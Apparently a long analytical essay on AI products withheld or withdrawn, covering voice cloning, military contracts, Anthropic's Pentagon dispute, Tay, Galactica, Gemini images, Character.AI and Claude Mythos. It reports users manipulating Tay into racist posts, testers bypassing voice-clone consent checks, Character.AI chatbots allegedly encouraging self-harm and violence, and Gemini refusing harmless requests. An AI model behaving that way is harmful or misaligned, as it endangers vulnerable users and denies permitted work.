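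OpenAI's partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It said it did not release the tool more widely because of the risk of misuse, and mentioned that 2024 was an election year. It wanted any wide release to include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block copies of prominent people's voices.

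The function later returned as Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for OpenAI's business customers, but only for "eligible" ones who went through its sales staff. OpenAI still had that restriction in October 2026. The speaker must read out a set sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample to be cloned, which can last no more than a minute. Each organisation can create up to 20 cloned voices. Any customer who builds software on OpenAI's models can create a voice from a written description, but must not ask for an imitation of a named person.

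Voice Engine's main function was available to some customers by late 2026, but not to the public. The consent recording is the first safeguard OpenAI asked for in 2024. The company's guide does not describe a no-go list, though OpenAI could run one without telling customers. This partial reversal was more orderly than the launch of Bard because OpenAI named a safeguard in advance and then built it.

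### What anyone could buy

The start-up ElevenLabs opened a public test of its voice software in January 2023, the same month Microsoft published VALL-E. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were spreading fake clips of celebrities, and ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers to make abuse easier to trace.

Two years later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* described a test of such companies' consent checks. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that at ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past that by playing the audio from a computer.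 NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone and Resemble $1, while the other services were free.

The sixth company, Descript, did best by requiring a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. But a fraudster could clone the voice with another service and have the clone read the statement. The same trick may work on OpenAI's set sentence, so this kind of check depends partly on how strict other companies are. OpenAI probably gets more protection from choosing its customers, because it can then hold a known business responsible. By May 2026 xAI was also offering custom voices, which customers could make on its website from a clip of up to 120 seconds.

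### VibeVoice, and why recall failed

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice for anyone to download. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of spoken conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the speech-generating code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe the misuse.

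In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) promised to keep the page disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No company could meet that condition for software that strangers run on their own computers. Users had made a backup by 4 September, and the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model was still available for download as VibeVoice in August 2026. Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version in May 2026, so the official withdrawal was also incomplete. Removing the code made VibeVoice harder for newcomers to find and install but did not affect existing copies.

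In December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. This time it supplied the voices in a processed form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. This resembled OpenAI's arrangement in 2023, when the public could generate speech only in voices the company had chosen.

### Whether withholding reduced harm

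The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to count AI-related fraud separately. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. Calls that imitated a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million. Businesses lost $30 million to fraudulent payment requests involving AI, but iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that this figure covers AI-written emails as well as cloned voices.

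Actual losses from voice cloning may be much higher, because the FBI counted only complaints that mentioned AI, and someone fooled by a good clone may never suspect that the voice was fake. But some victims may also have mistaken an ordinary impostor on a bad phone line for AI. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether losses rose as cloning spread, let alone what would have happened if Microsoft or Meta had released its model in 2023.

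The known cases suggest that criminals had little need for the withheld models. Cox used ElevenLabs to get into his own bank account, and the security company Pindrop concluded that the fake Biden calls were very probably made with ElevenLabs software too. By 2023 almost anyone could find a comparable tool, so by Commey's reasoning, withholding the models protected few people. It may have protected people with very little speech online, because VALL-E can clone a voice from a recording as short as a voicemail greeting, while a weaker tool might need a longer one.

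Keeping the weights private probably did more good than declining to sell a service. Even ElevenLabs could ban a customer or keep records for the police, whereas Microsoft had no such control over copies of VibeVoice. If Meta had published Voicebox in 2023, it would have given fraudsters a tool that no one could shut down. A hosted service with OpenAI's present checks would have offered them little that they could not get more easily elsewhere.

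Competition did not force Microsoft and Meta to change course as it had forced Google. The voice-cloning market was valuable, and investors valued ElevenLabs at $3.3 billion in January 2025, but ElevenLabs did not threaten either company's main business the way ChatGPT threatened Google's search advertising. Microsoft and Meta could leave voice cloning to others, and a release that led to a well-publicised fraud might have cost them more than the sales were worth.

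OpenAI also hoped that previewing Voice Engine would warn people about voice cloning. It urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, a change that would protect people from every cloning tool. In July 2025, 16 months later, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity.

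## Military work: Google's withdrawal in 2018 and Anthropic's refusal in 2026

A government can use its legal powers against a company that turns it down, an option customers did not have when Microsoft and Meta kept voice cloning from the public. Google left a US military project in 2018 and faced no official penalty. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, and President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

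### Google leaves Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of AI. The project began with drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google signed a contract that September to supply AI tools for analysing the footage, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal the deal.

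The press revealed the contract in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. The letter also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google replied that its work was "nonoffensive", which SiliconANGLE (2018) took to mean that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. But the employees' objection went further, because software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage can help the military choose targets.

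On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The protest was clearly the trigger. Greene had been pushing to sell cloud services to the government, and although executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. This evidence predates the decision and shows that Google gave up business it wanted. Evidence of that kind was missing when IBM left facial recognition. Still, $250 million was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and losing scarce AI researchers might have cost more.

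Six days later Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which listed applications that the company would not design or deploy. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The promises were narrower than the ban the employees had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left it arguable whether the principles ruled out software like Maven's, which analyses images but does not decide whether to strike.

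The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Google because other technology giants had also wanted the Maven contract (The Intercept, 2019). In March 2019 Google told staff that another company would take over the work and might run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System now sorts and analyses intelligence for American commanders.

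### The pledge disappears

Google began returning to defence work long before it changed its principles. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may have cost it less than the contract's value suggests. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion in total.

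Staff protests meanwhile became much less effective. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. When employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of ruled-out applications, including the promises on weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

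Human Rights Watch objected that the change showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that Google had not consulted its employees or the public. Google gave reasons based on world politics and cited no finding that AI weapons had become safer. Those reasons would have applied, at least in part, in 2018, when American officials were already warning about competition with China. Since then the government market for AI had grown a great deal, and Google's rivals were selling to it.

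In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. Google employees protested again in 2026 over a new Pentagon AI contract, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that their leverage now appeared limited. The refusal that followed the 2018 protest formally lasted about six and a half years, though in practice it ended sooner.

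### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", among other uses, as Judge Rita Lin recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

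In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations but kept these two.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to weapons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. He thought Claude could not yet operate weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might resolve his objection to weapons but would make the surveillance problem worse.

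Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

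On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about any planned use than about who should set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the same case more calmly, arguing that officials who answer to the President and the public must control the conduct of war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a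 risk even if it never intends sabotage.

The charge that Anthropic sought a veto had some basis. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to call during an operation. But a customer that agrees to a limit in advance can plan around it, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the restrictions.

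### The penalties, and what rivals signed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unconnected with defence. The Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access within days.

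OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract reflected its opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force. It also planned to run its models with its own technical safeguards. A few days later, after public criticism, it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Hegseth's memorandum applied to every AI contract, so Google presumably accepted similar terms in 2026.

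Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, but the two companies' positions did differ. OpenAI's limits followed existing law and Pentagon policy and would change if either did, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would stay the same regardless.

### Two courts, two answers

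Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the department had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | Suspended the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
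| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Next step | Ruling still in force in late September | Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October |

In her first order, issued in March, Lin wrote that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The order gave Anthropic less relief than it seemed to, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not affect the second designation at all.

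The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, took the dispute to the press and questioned one use of Claude in an operation. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access its models remotely. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department installed it, and the department tested each new model before using it. The questioning of the operation was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

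Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised its product. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

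The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that continued use of Claude "presented a statutorily covered national-security risk". The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a national-security risk.

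The laws' wording may help explain the split, since section 3252 is about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person". But the judges also disagreed about why the department had acted. In April the D.C. Circuit had described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Lin thought the publicity mattered more, and that the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. If she is right, another company could refuse the same terms and escape punishment by staying silent, whereas silence would not help on the D.C. Circuit's account.

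Even Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and in practice it has turned to others. The department's own instructions gave it 180 days from early March, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September it was still preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Early that month, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), which carried a BBC report, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including Claude within Maven. The department had widened its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting.

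Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs the Maven system, so he had reason to reassure the Pentagon, but the change took only about seven months even though Claude was built into classified systems.

The D.C. Circuit case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

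### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft made a narrower withdrawal in 2025, after journalists reported a customer's use of its technology that the company had not established itself. On 6 August, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that earlier reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

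This time Microsoft brought in outside lawyers. On 25 September Brad Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. He also acknowledged that the newspaper had helped, because privacy commitments had kept Microsoft from looking at the customer's data.

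Employees had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and in August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several protesters. The campaign kept attention on the contracts inside the company, but the published details of one unit's conduct best explain why Microsoft acted when it did and why it continued the rest of its work for the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre in August and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its terms, but this probably did not end the surveillance.

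Its experience also shows a weakness in Anthropic's position. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude either, so it might have learned of a breach only from a leak, and leaks are less likely in classified work than in most other work.

### Staff pressure and company policy

Google's leaders wanted Maven and gave it up because staff objected, so the refusal depended on the staff's ability to put pressure on them. By 2024 Google was willing to fire protesters, and it later withdrew its written pledge without having to persuade them. Anthropic's leaders chose their own limits and had more to lose by abandoning them. The company told the court that doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

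The contrast is not complete, because Amodei could also have faced a staff revolt if he had given in. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers were supplying the Pentagon. They had no power over the contract, but Lin's ruling includes their argument that the penalties would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

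How each company refused also mattered. Google finished its contract and left the Pentagon free to hire someone else on any terms it liked. Anthropic offered to leave but preferred to stay and keep its conditions, while Claude was already part of classified systems and the country was at war. The Pentagon could see Google's decision as a supplier losing interest and Anthropic's as a challenge to its authority.

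Anthropic risked more than Google. It could have lost up to $200 million of Pentagon work. It estimated that the full penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic made the large estimates while trying to persuade a judge that it had suffered serious harm, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the predicted loss.

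The refusal also brought publicity. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store within days of the ban, and the government's lawyers noted in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen. That growth had many causes, and Anthropic could not have counted on it in February, when it faced a three-day ultimatum and had no injunction. Its refusal is therefore stronger evidence of willingness to accept losses than Google's exit, even if the losses turn out to be smaller than Anthropic feared.

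What other companies could lose by refusing the Pentagon depends largely on the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A supplier that reads the ruling the same way may prefer to accept "all lawful uses" at the start, when nobody outside the negotiations would know that it had wanted a limit.

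## Products withdrawn after launch

Anthropic set its two limits on military use in advance, because of harms it expected. A company that withdraws a product after launch usually has better evidence, because users have already encountered the fault. But it has less freedom, because critics are demanding a response, some customers may depend on the product, and the company has to admit a mistake.

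| Product | From launch to withdrawal | Trigger | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay (2016) | Less than a day | Racist posts | A more cautious chatbot with another name |
| Meta's Galactica demo (2022) | Two to three days | Scientists' criticism of invented facts | Nothing |
| Google Gemini's images of people (2024) | About three weeks | Historically false pictures | A repaired version, after six months |
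| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s (2025) | About three years | Lawsuits and pressure from regulators | Nothing by early December 2026 |

### Faults that users found within weeks

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched a Twitter chatbot called Tay, meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Users soon got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

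Two days later, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the developers had built in filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. He also argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. This is the best argument for launching first and correcting later, and Tay partly supports it, since the tests had missed the problem. But Microsoft could have learned the same thing from a few thousand invited users, as OpenAI later tried to do with DALL-E 2.

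Microsoft said that Tay would return only once the company felt sure it could "better anticipate malicious intent". It did not explain how it would judge that. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the chatbot back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and shut it down again after it posted about drugs. That December Microsoft launched a replacement, Zo, which avoided subjects such as politics and religion. It closed Zo in 2019.

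Galactica was a language model for scientists that Meta trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts to summarise research, organise information and annotate proteins. Meta opened a public demo on 15 November 2022. Scientists showed that the model attributed invented papers to real researchers and wrote confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space. The team paused the demo on 17 November. In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), it thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for the pause.

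Meta withdrew only Galactica's demo. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted at the end of the month that anyone could still use the model's code. The withdrawal stopped casual visitors from producing embarrassing examples, but did little to stop a determined person from mass-producing fake papers. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained publicly about the critics, which suggests that at least part of the company thought the product was acceptable. ChatGPT, which also invented facts, appeared 13 days after the pause and stayed online. Galactica may have been held to a stricter standard because it was sold as a source of scientific knowledge, but the contrast shows that a withdrawal can depend as much on how people receive a product as on its faults.

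Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 had got Black and Asian people in uniform. Google had tuned the image generator, which used Imagen 2, to show a range of people. This was an attempt to correct a bias towards lighter-skinned people, which the Imagen team had given in 2022 as one reason for not releasing the original Imagen.

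In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the errors. The tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. A few days later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he hoped to have it back within weeks, but Google only began restoring it six months later, in late August, for paying subscribers and with a newer model. The feature still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

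All three companies acted quickly because the faults were easy to see. Anyone could post a screenshot, and each new one embarrassed the company further. The harm was mostly offence and misinformation, and none of the three products earned much money on its own, so switching it off cost less than keeping it running. At Character.AI the alleged harm was far worse, but it happened in private conversations, and the company took much longer to act.

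### Character.AI and its teenage users

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built Character.AI after Google refused to release their chatbot. The service opened to the public in September 2022 and lets people create and talk to "characters", including imitations of celebrities and cartoon figures. It accepted users aged 13 and over.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his breakdown and death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide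 in 2023, brought a similar claim.

Two Texas families sued in December 2024, alleging psychological abuse of children aged 11 and 17. They claimed that a chatbot had encouraged one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

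The company first tried to fix the product by introducing a separate model for teenagers, with stricter filters, in December 2024. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That made a large damages award more likely. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children. In October California passed a law that set safety rules for companion chatbots and let injured users sue. On 28 October two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, announced a bill to bar minors from using AI companions.

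The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop everyone under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day, a limit it planned to lower. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company also promised a new system for checking ages. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

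Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It thereby accepted that better filters might not solve the problem. Futurism pointed out that the company neither mentioned the lawsuits in its announcement nor cited any safety research of its own. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the decision "a very bold step".

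The decision was voluntary only in that no law or court order required it, and it went further than California's new rules. But Garcia had sued a year earlier, and by October 2025 the company could expect more lawsuits and perhaps a federal ban. Each new teenage user added to its possible liability and probably brought in little subscription revenue. The litigation and the regulators' questions together best explain the timing, and their effects are hard to separate because the states began investigating after Garcia sued. Meta had deleted its faceprints under similar pressure, but only after it had agreed to pay a settlement. Character.AI and Google settled with several families in January 2026, after the restriction took effect, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

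Acting late also created a danger that acting in 2022 would have avoided. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers who lost a chatbot companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the restriction a "good first step" but shared Halpern's concern. She also objected that adults still had access to the features that foster dependence.

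### Whether the restriction held

Character.AI seems to have kept the restriction through 2026, though with gaps. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general acknowledged in a court notice that the company had voluntarily limited minors' access. They warned that the limits were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

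Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier, which made a buyer a real possibility. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The restriction may have added to its losses but was probably not the main cause. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company acknowledged that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble.

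States then entered a dispute over the users' data. Their attorneys general claimed that 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer would keep the service running but would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

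Leaving out the existing accounts protects those teenagers' conversations but would not stop the new owner from admitting other teenagers later. The buyer promised to maintain high safety standards but did not specifically promise to keep the age restriction. A company's voluntary promise can have little effect after a sale unless a court or a contract binds the new owner.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a federal duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. One of its reasons is that teenagers may move from a cautious company's chatbot to one with fewer safeguards, which Character.AI's restriction could not prevent. A duty of care would apply to every supplier, though it would still require reliable ways to tell who is a minor.

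### Sora and the adult mode for ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its Sora video app. It said that it was narrowing its focus as demand for computing power grew, and that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Press reports described falling use and high running costs. The app had caused trouble over fake videos of real people soon after its launch, but OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure.

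OpenAI's explanation therefore largely matches the reporting. OpenAI set no safety condition for bringing Sora back, and The Information later reported a plan to revive it. A company that closes a product to save computing power can reopen it when capacity or demand changes, without making it any safer.

The planned ChatGPT adult mode is harder to classify. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. The company postponed the launch more than once, and in early March 2026 it said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

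The first explanation was commercial and the second was about harm, and both may be true. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI's age-checking software mistook some minors for adults, a serious problem for a company already facing lawsuits over teenagers' use of ChatGPT. OpenAI never launched the feature, so it postponed a plan rather than withdrawing a product. The decision was closer to restraint than the closure of Sora was, but because investors were worried and OpenAI had competing priorities, it is weak evidence that the company gave up something it badly wanted.

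### Why Google repaired its product

Of the four withdrawn products, only Google's returned to public use. Google could fix the fault without removing what people liked about the feature, because users wanted pictures of people but not historically inaccurate ones. It also had a commercial reason to spend six months on the repair, since image generation was part of a chatbot it was selling in competition with OpenAI's.

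Microsoft and Meta had less reason to keep Tay and Galactica running. Both were experiments with no paying customers, and their names had become jokes. The companies lost little by closing them and kept working on chatbots. Microsoft replaced Tay within nine months. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a more general language model, to approved researchers, without a public demo that could produce more embarrassing screenshots.

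Character.AI's product would have been much harder to repair, because the families blamed the same intimacy that attracted teenagers. Filters could remove explicit replies, but a lonely 14-year-old could still become attached to a character that always answered. To make the product safe for teenagers, the company had to change it into something else, which is roughly what it attempted with videos and stories.

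## Frontier models given only to selected users in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and Google chose to give some of their frontier models to a small group first, and OpenAI did the same when the US government asked. Waiting for users to find faults is more dangerous with a model that is good at breaking into computers than it was with Gemini's pictures, where the damage was mostly embarrassment. Attackers could use such a model while its maker worked on a fix.

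### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash or take over a computer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

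Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how they used the model to search for security flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

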